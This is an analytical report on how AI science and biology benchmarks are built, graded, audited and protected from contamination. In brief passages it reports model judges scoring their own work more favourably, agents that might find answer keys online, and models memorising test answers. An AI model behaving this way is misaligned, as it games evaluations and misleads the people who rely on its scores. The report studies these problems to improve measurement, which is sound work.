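About half of the tasks (53%) come with files, such as images, spreadsheets or DNA sequences. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with files or web links. GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%, respectively. GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 was therefore about 15 points on text-only tasks and about six on tasks with files or links.

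The LifeSciBench paper concludes that using files is a major bottleneck. This is plausible, but the tasks with files are different from those without, and they may also require harder analysis. LABBench2 avoids this problem by presenting the same question about a figure in three ways. A similar test for LifeSciBench could put the relevant contents of a file into the prompt and measure how much the score improves.

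GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of translation tasks but only about 30% of analysis or design tasks. It did best on communication, at 71.1%, though that workflow has only nine tasks. It passed 14.8% of tasks with a numerical answer. OpenAI suggests that stricter grading partly explains the low numerical pass rate, because a small slip in a calculation can fail the whole task. A written explanation with a similar slip would usually keep most of its points.

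### Requests from working scientists in K-Bench

K-Bench, from August 2026, starts from requests that people sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial agent for scientific work. Brueckner and colleagues, who all work for the company that runs the agent, drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 and kept the 178 that all nine tested models completed. Of these, 59 were in the life sciences and 59 in clinical and health research. Each model received the user's first message word for word, along with any attached files.

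Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max, graded the results. They read each answer and a log of the agent's actions, and opened the files it had produced. They used one general rubric for all the requests, scoring eight qualities, such as scientific accuracy and honesty, and the work as a whole from 0 to 10. An 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work after minor edits.

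GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average overall score, 8.04, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 7.62. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 7.46 and cost $0.15 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $8.51. All nine models scored higher on communication, where they averaged 7.33, than on scientific accuracy, where they averaged 6.22. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges reported in 31.4% of their assessments. They reported misuse of statistics in 8.4% of assessments in the life sciences and 1.1% in chemistry and materials.

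Attached files made less difference to the best models on K-Bench than on LifeSciBench. The average score across all nine K-Bench models was 6.36 without files and 5.85 with them, but the weaker models accounted for most of the drop, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher with files. One reason may be that K-Bench tested newer models. Another may be that its general rubric penalizes a wrong detail less than a LifeSciBench rubric that specifies the exact result.

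### The biology part of FrontierScience

FrontierScience (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is an older OpenAI benchmark that covers physics, chemistry and biology. It has 100 short-answer questions in the style of science olympiads and 60 research tasks, 20 of them in biology. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote the research tasks, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours. All the tasks are text-only, so they don't test the use of images or data files.

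OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) grades each research task on a 10-point rubric, with a pass mark of seven. Its sample rubric gives half a point for mentioning the right process without explaining what controls it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for the highest pass rate, 25% across the three subjects. Models did best on chemistry, followed by biology and then physics.

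UK Government BEIS's separate implementation of *FrontierScience* labels every task by subject, so testers can score biology separately. But with only 20 research tasks, a pass rate of 25% would have a sampling error of about 19 points either way. *FrontierScience* also has no human baseline, and Wang and colleagues note that the questions are so specialised that one might require experts from each specialty.

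### Real requests compared with commissioned tasks

K-Bench is a better test than LifeSciBench of whether an agent can guess what a user wants, which is a normal part of working for someone else. People who write benchmark tasks know the answer will be graded, so they tend to include everything needed to solve the problem, but users often leave some of it out. In the shortest quarter of K-Bench requests, the median length is 96 bytes, about one short sentence.

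But K-Bench samples a single week of requests to one product, and what its customers wanted from an AI agent may differ from what scientists do all day. A scientist who doesn't trust AI with an important decision won't send it to an agent, so the hardest decisions may be missing. Brueckner and colleagues also dropped 22 sessions that at least one model did not complete, often because it refused, which removes requests close to the companies' safety limits. K-Bench uses only the first message of each session, although a vague request often becomes clear in the second or third.

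Commissioning tasks lets a benchmark cover rare but important work and give each task its own rubric. However, the selection depends on the writers' idea of what is typical, and it can be unbalanced. For example, scientists spend much of their time writing and presenting, but only nine of LifeSciBench's 750 tasks are about communication.

A better design might combine the two approaches by drawing real requests at random and asking experts to write a rubric for each. BenchBench-Protocol comes close, with expert rubrics based on changes scientists made to protocols. Experts would still need to find out what each user was trying to achieve, which is easier if the user is available to answer questions.

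### Agreement between judges and experts

Model judges are cheap. K-Bench's 4,806 assessments cost $997, or about 21 cents each, which is less than any expert would charge to open several files and grade a long analysis. The saving is worthwhile only if the judges grade roughly as experts would, and the three benchmarks provide very little evidence on whether they do.

| Benchmark | Model judge and experts | Different model judges | Different experts |
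|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | Describes a comparison but gives no figures | No figures | At least 90% support required for answers that cannot be verified; no figures on grading |
| K-Bench | No human graded any answer | Rank agreement of 0.955; average scores up to 1.0 point apart | No figures |
| FrontierScience | Grades should differ by at most 0.5 of 10 points; no measured agreement | No figures | Writers and reviewers had to agree on each task; no figures on grading |

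In a separate test of laboratory protocols written by models, Persaud and colleagues found in preliminary checks that their automated grader matched human experts, but they call for a more rigorous study before anyone relies on this result. Biologists usually agreed with BioProBench's judge, but that judge only had to compare a stated reason with a known error, which is easier than grading a treatment recommendation against 25 criteria.

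The missing figures for agreement among experts matter just as much. A judge that agreed with experts on 80% of passes and failures would be about as good as another expert if two experts grading the same answers also agreed on 80%, but a poor substitute if they agreed on 95%.

In FrontierScience, an answer with 7 points passes and one with 6.5 fails. The judge, GPT-5, is instructed to follow the rubric even when the rubric seems wrong. This makes the grading more consistent, but a mistake in the rubric affects every model's score.

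### What K-Bench found about its own judges

In Brueckner and colleagues' study, the three judges' rankings of the nine models had a Kendall's W of 0.955, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This high agreement is less impressive because the models differ widely in quality and most are easy to rank. The judges disagreed on which of the top two was better.

The judges also disagreed on how good the work was. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22.2% of the results fully successful, while Qwen3.8 Max gave that rating to 48.9% of the same results. No model reached an average score of 8 from GPT-5.6 Sol, but two did from each of the other judges. The judges differed most on scientific accuracy, by an average of 1.47 points, and least on communication, by 0.59. Judging scientific accuracy requires knowledge of the field, so comparison with experts would help most there.

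Two of the judges were also among the nine models being tested. To check whether a judge favours itself, Brueckner and colleagues compare the gap between its own score and everyone else's with the same gap according to the other judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the published averages give

(7.90 − 5.05) − (8.11 − 6.09) = 0.83

GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and the other models 5.05 on average, while the other two judges gave it 8.11 and the other models 6.09. It therefore scored itself 0.21 points lower than the other judges did, but scored the other models 1.04 points lower. This 0.83-point difference in its own favor appeared even though the testers had removed the models' names. For Grok 4.5, the difference was only 0.11.

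This is enough to decide first place, since GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points. Qwen3.8 Max, the only judge that was not a contestant, ranked Claude Opus 5 first by 8.29 to 8.20, nearly a tie.

### Points for saying more

Long answers have an advantage under many rubrics even if the judge is fair. In the six sample rubrics from LifeSciBench, criteria only add points, so irrelevant suggestions don't lower an answer's score.

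One of these rubrics gives only five of its 72 points for the correct conclusion. The question is whether experiments in mice provide enough evidence to support an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, and the correct answer is that they don't. The mice had human immune cells in their brains, so the experiments revealed little about effects elsewhere in the body. The other 67 points are for identifying limitations of the evidence. An answer could list every limitation, wrongly conclude that the evidence is good enough, and still score 93%.

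Judges may also favour long answers, a bias that Brueckner and colleagues list among the known faults of model judges. K-Bench partly counteracts this by including suitable length in its communication score. Liu and colleagues write that LifeSciBench criteria can deduct points as well as award them, but they don't report how often this happens or how scores vary with length. A simple test would be to add correct but irrelevant paragraphs to some answers and grade them again. Deducting points for false or unsupported claims would also reduce what an answer gains from a long list, and would make the score better reflect how useful the answer is to someone who has to act on it.

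## How questions are written, checked and corrected

Model judges and grading programs depend on an answer key or rubric, and a mistake in it affects every model's score. To prevent such mistakes, benchmark makers recruit experts to draft questions and other experts to review them. Some also test the questions on people or models, and many correct errors found after release. Each step removes some bad questions, but it can also bias the benchmark towards certain subjects or kinds of answer.

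### Two ways to build a question set

Experts write and review the questions for both the VCT and LABBench2, but the reviewers check for different things. The LABBench2 column covers its questions about papers, patents, trials, figures, tables and supplementary files.

| Stage | VCT | LABBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research | Contractors with a doctorate in biology or a related field, or studying for one |
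| Starting material | The writers' own laboratory work | Documents from the team or chosen by the writer |
| Review | Double-blind review and editing by other experts | Several rounds by the same group of contractors and by in-house experts |
| Extra check | Non-experts try to find the answer online | Reviewers check that only the intended source gives the answer |

SecureBio found many of its question writers at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting, because the project was hard to explain in a cold email. This is a good way to reach active researchers. But virologists who volunteer for a project on AI may be more enthusiastic or more worried about AI than their colleagues, which could influence the problems they write about.

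In double-blind review, writers and reviewers don't know each other's identity, so a doctoral student can reject a professor's question without worrying about the consequences. But a reviewer who sees the proposed answer may find it convincing, even if she would have given a different one herself. Having reviewers answer first and compare afterwards is safer, much as the BioPRM team did with its protocol errors.

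The search test removes questions that need no expertise. For example, if a question asks why a DNA sample gave a smeared band and the supplier's troubleshooting page lists the cause, a non-expert would find it in minutes and the question would be dropped. The remaining questions are harder to look up, so their answers are also harder for an outsider to check. The evidence for a VCT answer is often only the agreement of a few virologists. VCT's final set has 322 questions, after more than a third of the drafts were removed.

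For LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues had reviewers confirm that each answer was correct and in the source, and that the question gave enough information to find that source. The answer to a question about a figure must not appear anywhere else, even in the main text of the same paper. Anyone with access to the paper can repeat most of these checks, but no reviewer can search the whole literature to prove that an answer appears nowhere else. Any mistake in the paper also carries over to the answer key unless a reviewer notices a conflict with another source.

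### Selecting questions that models get wrong

The Center for AI Safety, which helped make the VCT, used models to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a general exam it released with Scale AI in January 2025. The exam now has 2,500 public questions, of which 11% are on biology and medicine and 7% on chemistry.

The exam's journal article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how the organisers attracted nearly 1,000 contributors. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on several leading models. The question could proceed only if the models failed or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing.

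Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that language models could not answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped the writers improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from the roughly 6,000 candidates that remained. Reviewers did not have to verify a writer's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

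The trouble with this filter is that a model can fail a question because it is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the writer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to

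50 / (190 + 50) ≈ 21%

The actual filter was about as strict, since only 19% of attempts passed. If 4% of all attempts had a wrong answer key, then about 22% of the questions that reached reviewers would have had a wrong key. This estimate is rough because contributors could try several versions of one question. But it shows that reviewers needed to be especially thorough after such a filter, and five minutes is very little time to check a question at the edge of a specialist field.

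The prizes may have made this worse. A contributor whose question is too easy can make it deeper, but adding a trick or an obscure detail is quicker. The filter also biases scores against the models used in it, because the exam consists of questions they got wrong. A model with different weaknesses has an advantage unrelated to its general ability.

### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse noticed errors in the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam when it tested its own literature agents on them. Its audit reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only answers in these subjects directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. A LessWrong post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), quotes the audit at length.

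FutureHouse audited 321 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It compared the answers with published papers using Crow, an agent based on its open-source program PaperQA2, and also consulted independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published work contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the result depended on how one interpreted the question.

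FutureHouse gave several examples:

- One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The key says oganesson. Only five atoms of it have ever been made, chemists predict that it would be a solid, and published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered radon, the rarest natural one, would be marked wrong.
- Another asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The key says one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials, while the contents of an ampoule must be used immediately.
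- A third asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The key says nectar, but FutureHouse could find no good source for this.

The snakefly example is the weakest of the three because it relies on a failure to find a record rather than on contrary evidence. FutureHouse concedes that a keyword search may have missed an existing record. The example is still a fair criticism of the question, because the exam's rules required an answer that experts would accept as the only correct one.

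### How the audit could be biased

Combining an agent with experts makes sense because the agent can search more papers than a person has time for, and the expert can tell whether a paper bears on the question. But an expert who sees the agent's verdict first may be too ready to agree with it. An audit could reduce this risk by giving some experts the question without the agent's report and comparing their verdicts with those of experts who saw it.

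Relying on published papers can also make the error rate look too high. The exam accepted questions based on unpublished research, so a correct new result could appear to conflict with older papers. The agent could also miss errors. FutureHouse traced the ampoule answer to a possible source, an easily misread presentation slide, and found that research agents often make the same mistake, which would lead them to confirm the wrong answer key.

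FutureHouse also had an interest in the result. It builds literature agents, so it benefits from showing that the agents can find errors and from blaming the exam for questions the agents failed. It had also published a competing benchmark, LAB-Bench. This doesn't make its examples wrong, and anyone can check them, but it is a reason to want a second audit.

The stated margin of error looks too small. For a rate of 29% in a sample of 321 questions, the usual formula gives about five points either way. Even a correct margin would cover only chance in the selection of questions, not mistakes by an agent or expert in judging an answer.

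Some press coverage also overstated the scope of the finding. The Decoder's headline, *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*, applies the figure to the whole exam, although the article limits it to biology and chemistry.

### The makers' reply

In September 2025, Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. They had commissioned another expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They put the rate for the whole exam at 15.4%. They argue that such rates are normal for difficult benchmarks and that even physicians often disagree on complex health topics.

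They also point out that the result depends on how many experts must object for a question to be flagged. If one is enough, their figure for the biology, chemistry and health questions rises from 18% to 25%, very close to the lower end of FutureHouse's range. That 7-point rise means the counting rule probably explains more than half of the 11-point gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

An invented example shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose 15% of answers are wrong, and each reviewer rejects 90% of the wrong answers but also 10% of the correct ones. A single reviewer would flag

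0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 22%

of the questions. If two reviewers worked independently and both had to object, they would flag only

0.15 × 0.9² + 0.85 × 0.1² ≈ 13%

One rule overstates the true rate and the other understates it. The true error rate in the biology and chemistry questions could likewise be between the two published estimates.

The exam's rules require each question to have a single, unambiguous answer. A question breaks those rules if experts can't agree on its answer, whoever turns out to be right. Calling the problem disagreement rather than error is therefore a weaker defence for this exam, though it is reasonable for a treatment decision on which good doctors differ.

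These faults remained even after Scale AI, in its *Humanity's Last Exam results*, offered the public a reward for reporting major errors. A bounty works well for mistakes that many readers can spot, but a wrong answer about snakeflies may go unnoticed for a long time because few people know enough about the subject to question it.

### What wrong keys do to scores

If 20% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on those questions and score 80%. It would score 82% at the lower estimated error rate of 18%, and 71% at the higher estimate of 29%.

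This ceiling makes a benchmark look less saturated than it is. If 20% of the questions have wrong answer keys and a model never matches a wrong key, a score of 76% means that it answered 95% of the remaining questions correctly, and that wrong keys account for 20 of the 24 points it lost.

To see the effect on comparisons, let e be the share of wrong keys, a the share of sound questions that a model gets right, and m the share of wrong keys that it happens to match. Its score is

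(1 − e)a + em

If 20% of an exam's answer key is wrong, two models that answer 60% and 50% of the questions correctly would score 48% and 40%, assuming they never match a wrong key. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, and the exam would need about 56% more questions to detect the smaller gap as reliably.

Wrong answer keys can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong. Model A gets 90% of the sound questions right and never matches a wrong key, while model B gets 85% right but matches a quarter of the wrong keys. Model A scores 72% and model B 73%. Model B could match wrong keys by repeating an error from the same misleading slide the question writer used, or by memorising the published key. When several models score within a few points of each other, a list of the questions they answered differently may be more useful than their ranking.

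### Corrected versions of the exam

FutureHouse released a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, which contains only questions that both its research tools and human experts had validated. It is better than the original for comparing models on biology and chemistry, but the selection introduces its own bias. Requiring answers that a literature agent can confirm will favour such agents, and FutureHouse's own most of all.

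In February 2026, a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a more extensive revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts checked the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged.

For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. Many of these had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The remaining 689 questions are labelled uncertain, in some cases because the experts could not agree.

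Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first check, more than 92% were well worded, but 38.2% had an invalid answer. A quick review may miss these errors, because a clear question with a confident explanation looks right unless the reviewer works out the answer.

The table shows how seven models scored on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

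| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
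| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models rank in the same order on the corrected exam as on the original, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max are no longer tied. The gaps between models changed more. GPT-5.2 was 5.6 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the original exam and 3.5 points behind on the corrected one. The gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8.

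Correcting the key therefore narrowed these gaps, although by the formula above it should have widened them. The formula assumes that the faulty questions are as hard as the others, and here they seem to be easier. For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so about 26% of the questions must have been changed. Grok 4.1 therefore got only about 24% of the unchanged questions right, compared with 43% of the changed ones after correction. The other six models also did better on the changed questions, though Gemini 3 Pro did only slightly better.

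This would be expected if the original filter had let in ordinary questions with wrong keys. Models' correct answers would have been marked wrong, and many of the questions would be fairly easy once the key was corrected. But other explanations are possible. Models helped to find and repair the faulty questions, so some corrections may have changed the key to answers that models tend to give. The unchanged questions also include uncertain ones, and any wrong keys among these would lower the scores on that set, making the corrected questions look easier by comparison.

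### Who has an interest in the results

Few groups have the expertise and money to build these tests, and most of those groups have a stake in the scores. Edison Scientific, for example, develops research agents and uses its benchmarks to improve them, so it may choose tasks its agents are designed for and overlook work they can't do. This matters less for its LABBench2 leaderboard, which compares other companies' models, than for tests in which Edison's own agents compete.

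OpenAI built LifeSciBench, GeneBench and FrontierScience, and tests its own models on them. It also made the open-response version of ProtocolQA that it uses in its safety assessments. The company benefits from high scores on research benchmarks, which help it sell a model, and from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, which make a model easier to release. The open-response format makes ProtocolQA harder, which serves the company's interest in low scores even if OpenAI chose the format for its realism, as it says it did.

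SecureBio works to prevent pandemics, and evidence that models have risky skills supports its case for more safeguards. This could influence which questions it asks and how it describes the results. It also licenses evaluations to AI companies, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. These pressures may partly cancel out, but a reader can't tell from a score how strong either was.

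One of the LABBench2 paper's 12 authors is a scientific consultant at Anthropic and was also a consultant at Edison during the project. The results show no sign of favouritism. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has the best scores on the sequence and cloning tasks, but programs check those answers, and GPT-5.2 has the highest score overall. The Alibaba team also tested one of its company's models, Qwen3-Max, on the exam the team had corrected. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, a smaller gain than four of the other six models made.

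### Which safeguards help with which problem

Outside review is the most direct protection against errors in the answer key and against the habits of a small group of question writers. It uncovered faults in the grading of GeneBench-Pro, for example. But reviewers usually judge the questions they are given and aren't asked what the benchmark should test, so they are unlikely to fix one that tests the wrong skills.

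Publishing a benchmark's questions and answers lets people with different interests look for errors, including people its makers would never have thought to ask. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam, and Phylo could correct BixBench, only because the questions and answers were public. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set of questions for detecting models that have memorised the public ones, but outsiders can't check the private set's answers.

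Replication helps check whether a company got a good score by choosing favourable settings. When Generality Labs reran GPT-5.2 on LABBench2, its results were close to the originals, so the published scores are unlikely to have come from an unusual set-up. Rerunning the benchmark doesn't detect errors in the answer key, though, because both runs use the same key and mark the same correct answers as wrong.

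None of these safeguards prevents benchmark makers from choosing tasks that suit them. The best protection is to compare benchmarks from groups with different interests. A model can easily do well on a cloning test from a company that sells AI models and badly on one from a company that sells laboratory software. Such a difference is a reason to look closely at what each test requires.

### Whether independent checking makes a benchmark more valid

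There is good evidence that outsiders find errors the makers missed. FutureHouse's audit led Phan and colleagues to commission a new review. Even by their lower estimate, experts disputed nearly one in five answers in biology, chemistry and health. Reviewers of MMLU and BixBench also found many faults after release.

It is less certain that the corrected benchmarks measure ability better. Zhai and colleagues report that models' confidence matched their results much more closely after the revision, and they take this as evidence that the corrections were sound. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between how sure a model claims to be and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28. But both scores and calibration would also improve if someone replaced each disputed answer with the one that most models gave, whether or not it was correct.

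The way people find errors has a similar bias. People notice a wrong answer key when several strong models disagree with it. If the models give the same wrong answer as the question writer, they are marked correct and nobody has a reason to recheck the question. Corrections therefore tend to raise scores, and the errors that remain are more likely to inflate them.

A fairer test would have new experts choose between the original and corrected answers without knowing which was which. It should include a random sample of undisputed questions to estimate how many errors the audits missed. Comparing independent with in-house curation would take more work: two teams could write questions from the same material, one with outside reviewers and one without, and a third group could check both sets. Neither the FutureHouse audit nor the Alibaba revision made such a comparison, so the evidence for independent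 curation is the errors it has found, not proof that it makes scores more accurate.

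## Public release, withheld questions and contamination

Outsiders can find errors in an answer key only if they can read it. But once questions and answers are online, developers may collect them in the training data for their next model. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out, which is called contamination. The term also covers an agent finding the answer key on the web during the test. In dual-use subjects, detailed questions and answers about dangerous work could also help someone do it.

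Suppose a benchmark question is about the length of a certain yeast protein. One model looks up the right database record and answers 412. Another model, which had the answer key in its training data, also answers 412. Both answers are marked correct, but only the first model could find the length of a protein that isn't in the benchmark.

### Who can get which questions

The table sorts the main suites by how much of them an outsider can obtain.

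| Access | Suite | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Open | LABBench2 | The tasks and the harness |
| Open | WMDP-Bio | The questions, but the texts for unlearning only on request |
| Partly open | LAB-Bench | 80% of the questions |
| Partly open | BenchBench-Cloning | The 15 construct-design tasks, with graders and solutions |
| On request | VCT | The questions, for organisations with a record of work on biosecurity or AI safety |
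| On request | ABC-Bench | The benchmark, for AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers |
| Closed | HPCT, MBCT and World-Class Biology | Scores and short descriptions |

The February announcement of LABBench2, a benchmark by Laurent and colleagues, mentions no private questions, and the public copy seems to be complete. It held all 168 LitQA3 questions, all 125 protocol questions and all 14 cloning scenarios when Generality Labs reran the benchmark in June. It stores them under the label "train", which normally marks training data, so a program that gathers training material could easily pick them up by mistake.

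It is less clear how much Benchling has made public. Sivakumar and colleagues link to the tasks, graders and reference solutions for construct design, but not to the 50 protocol tasks taken from scientists' notebooks.

SecureBio sends the VCT free to qualifying organisations, including the companies whose models the test measures, subject to export restrictions. Withholding the questions from the public therefore protects against accidental collection from the web, but not against a company that decides to train on them. The same is true of closed tests that SecureBio licenses to AI companies. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio has also supplied training data sets for several leading models, so it has to keep its test questions out of those data sets.

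### Withholding material because it is hazardous

WMDP-Bio was released without its most sensitive questions, and access to the accompanying texts is also restricted. Researchers who test unlearning need a collection of papers for the model to forget, which they must request through CAIS and SecureBio's form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*. Applicants name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to share the collection. Even if each paper is public, the list could save a malicious person some searching.

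Liu and colleagues left the prompt for ABC-Bench's DNA order screening task out of their paper. They argue that the benefits of systematic testing outweigh the risk of drawing attention to the abilities tested, partly because those abilities are already publicly documented. That argument is weaker for the screening task, since they also write that no published protocol exists for it, so leaving out the prompt is sensible. They also worded the prompt to hide the task's purpose, so publishing it could show others how to get a model's help, though they don't give this as a reason for withholding it. People who want to use the benchmark can write to SecureBio, according to its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*.

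Even a report on test results can reveal too much. When SecureBio quoted one of GPT-5.5's partial refusals on a protein-design task, it replaced the objective and the names of the correct tools with placeholders. Readers can see that the model refused and then gave correct answers, but they can't judge how useful those answers were.

Hazard is a good reason to keep the HPCT closed, but a weaker one for the MBCT, which covers routine laboratory methods. Keeping the MBCT closed also protects it from contamination, but SecureBio could publish half of the questions and keep some of that protection. Outsiders could then check a sample of the answer key.

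### Ways to detect contamination

The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the training data for the questions. Usually only the developer can do this, and a search for exact wording will miss translations and paraphrases. Benchmark makers can help by adding a canary string, a unique series of random characters, to every file. Developers can then filter out documents that contain it, and a model that can complete the string was probably trained on at least one of them. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it.

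Outsiders can check for contamination by looking for correct answers that a model should not be able to give. LABBench2's obscure database questions suit this well. GPT-5.2, which predates the benchmark, got only about six of the 86 right without tools. If a newer model got 40 right without tools, memorisation would be the most likely explanation. The check would be useful for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose training data may include the questions.

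An agent that finds answers online during a test leaves clearer evidence, since testers can read the log of pages it opened. Testers can easily prevent this when the task doesn't need the web, as in BenchBench-Cloning. Most LABBench2 tasks involve searching the web, so testers would have to block the pages that hold the questions and any copies of them.

A model may also have read the study behind a question. This is harder to avoid because most benchmarks draw on published research, but having read the study doesn't always help. Two of Benchling's construct-design tasks are based on papers from 2020 and 2021, and all eight systems failed every attempt at both.

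### How LAB-Bench's private questions could reveal memorisation

When FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in July 2024, it kept 20% of the questions private. Rodriques said the team would use them to monitor whether models had trained on the public ones. If the total of 2,457 questions includes the private ones, about 1,966 are public and 491 are private.

Suppose a new model scores 68% on the public questions and 60% on the private ones. If the two parts are equally hard, the private score shows what the model can do with questions it hasn't seen. Let a be that score and m the share of public questions whose answers it has memorised. It gets all the memorised questions right and a share a of the others, so its public score is

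m + (1 − m)a

and the gap between the two scores is m(1 − a). Here the gap is 0.08 and a is 0.60, so m is 0.08/0.40, or 20%. The model would have memorised about 390 answers.

Chance could also produce a gap. If p₁ is the public score and p₂ the private score, the 95% sampling error on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/1,966 + p₂(1 − p₂)/491)

The sampling error in the gap between these scores is 4.8 points, so a gap of eight points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Most of the error comes from the private part because it is much smaller. The next table shows how much a model could memorise before the gap exceeds the sampling error.

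| Private score | Gap needed | Public answers memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.6 points | 7% (about 130) |
| 60% | 4.8 points | 12% (about 240) |
| 90% | 2.9 points | 29% (about 570) |

The test is worst at detecting memorisation in the strongest models. A model that would get 90% right without memorising any answers gains little from doing so, and could have memorised hundreds without producing a clear gap. Even if a model had memorised as many answers as the table lists, chance would hide the gap about half the time.

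The public-private split is also of little use for small categories. If FutureHouse divided each category in the same proportion, about 33 of the 41 CloningScenarios questions are public and eight are private. At scores near 50%, the difference between the public and private scores would then have a margin of error of about 39 points.

### Why a small gap does not rule out memorisation

Sampling error is one of several reasons to distrust a small gap between the public and private scores. The private questions may have leaked too, since FutureHouse can test a commercial model only by sending them to the company that runs it. A model may also have memorised the papers behind the questions, which would raise both scores. Training on many similar questions would also raise both, although some of that improvement could be real skill.

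A large gap between public and withheld scores does not prove memorisation, because the public questions may be easier. A model trained before July 2024 can serve as a control. If it scores 3 points higher on the public part and a new model scores 8 points higher, only the 5-point difference between those gaps suggests contamination. That difference has a larger sampling error than a single gap, though testing both models on the same questions reduces it.

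Some LABBench2 questions could carry over contamination from LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues reworded part of LitQA2 for LitQA3, and a model that memorised an old answer could repeat it even without multiple-choice options. Testers could check for this by comparing scores on the reworded and new questions. They would also need an older model as a control, in case the reworded questions are easier.

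### What anyone has measured

Published measurements of contamination in biology benchmarks are hard to find. FutureHouse announced its plan for the private questions in 2024, but neither that announcement nor the paper on LABBench2 compares scores on the public and private questions. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement on LAB-Bench since 2024 comes from memorisation.

The closest thing to such a comparison is one between WMDP-Bio's public questions and the 122 withheld from release. It was made when the benchmark was new, so it could not detect training on the published questions. Repeating it with current models would be informative, but the private set is so small that, at scores around 80%, a gap would have to exceed about seven points to be distinguishable from chance.

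Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, suspect contamination in the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Models that reason at length scored above 90% on it but did poorly on questions about new findings. This gap is weak evidence of contamination. Predicting the result of a new study is much harder than answering a textbook question, so models would probably do worse on the new questions even if they had never seen MMLU-Pro.

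### Questions from newly published findings

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, DBench-Bio, tries to avoid contamination by using findings that are newer than the models. A program collects abstracts from leading journals in 12 areas of biology. A language model then writes a question and answer about each abstract's main finding, such as how a compound slows tumour growth. A language model also rates each pair from 1 to 5, and the benchmark keeps only those that score at least 4 for relevance to the field and 5 for both clarity and focus on the main result.

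The process can produce a new set every month without anyone writing questions by hand. Yang and colleagues tested models on findings from December 2025 and January 2026. Some systems could search the medical literature, but for the December set their searches covered only papers dated before 30 November. Searching alone improved scores very little, while agents that planned and searched in several steps did better than the same model by itself.

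One drawback is that the answer key is less reliable. New results sometimes turn out to be wrong, and nobody has had time to repeat these. Three experts rated 100 of the pairs, and the model's ratings agreed well with theirs, but the experts judged whether the questions were relevant, clear and about the main finding, not whether the finding was true.

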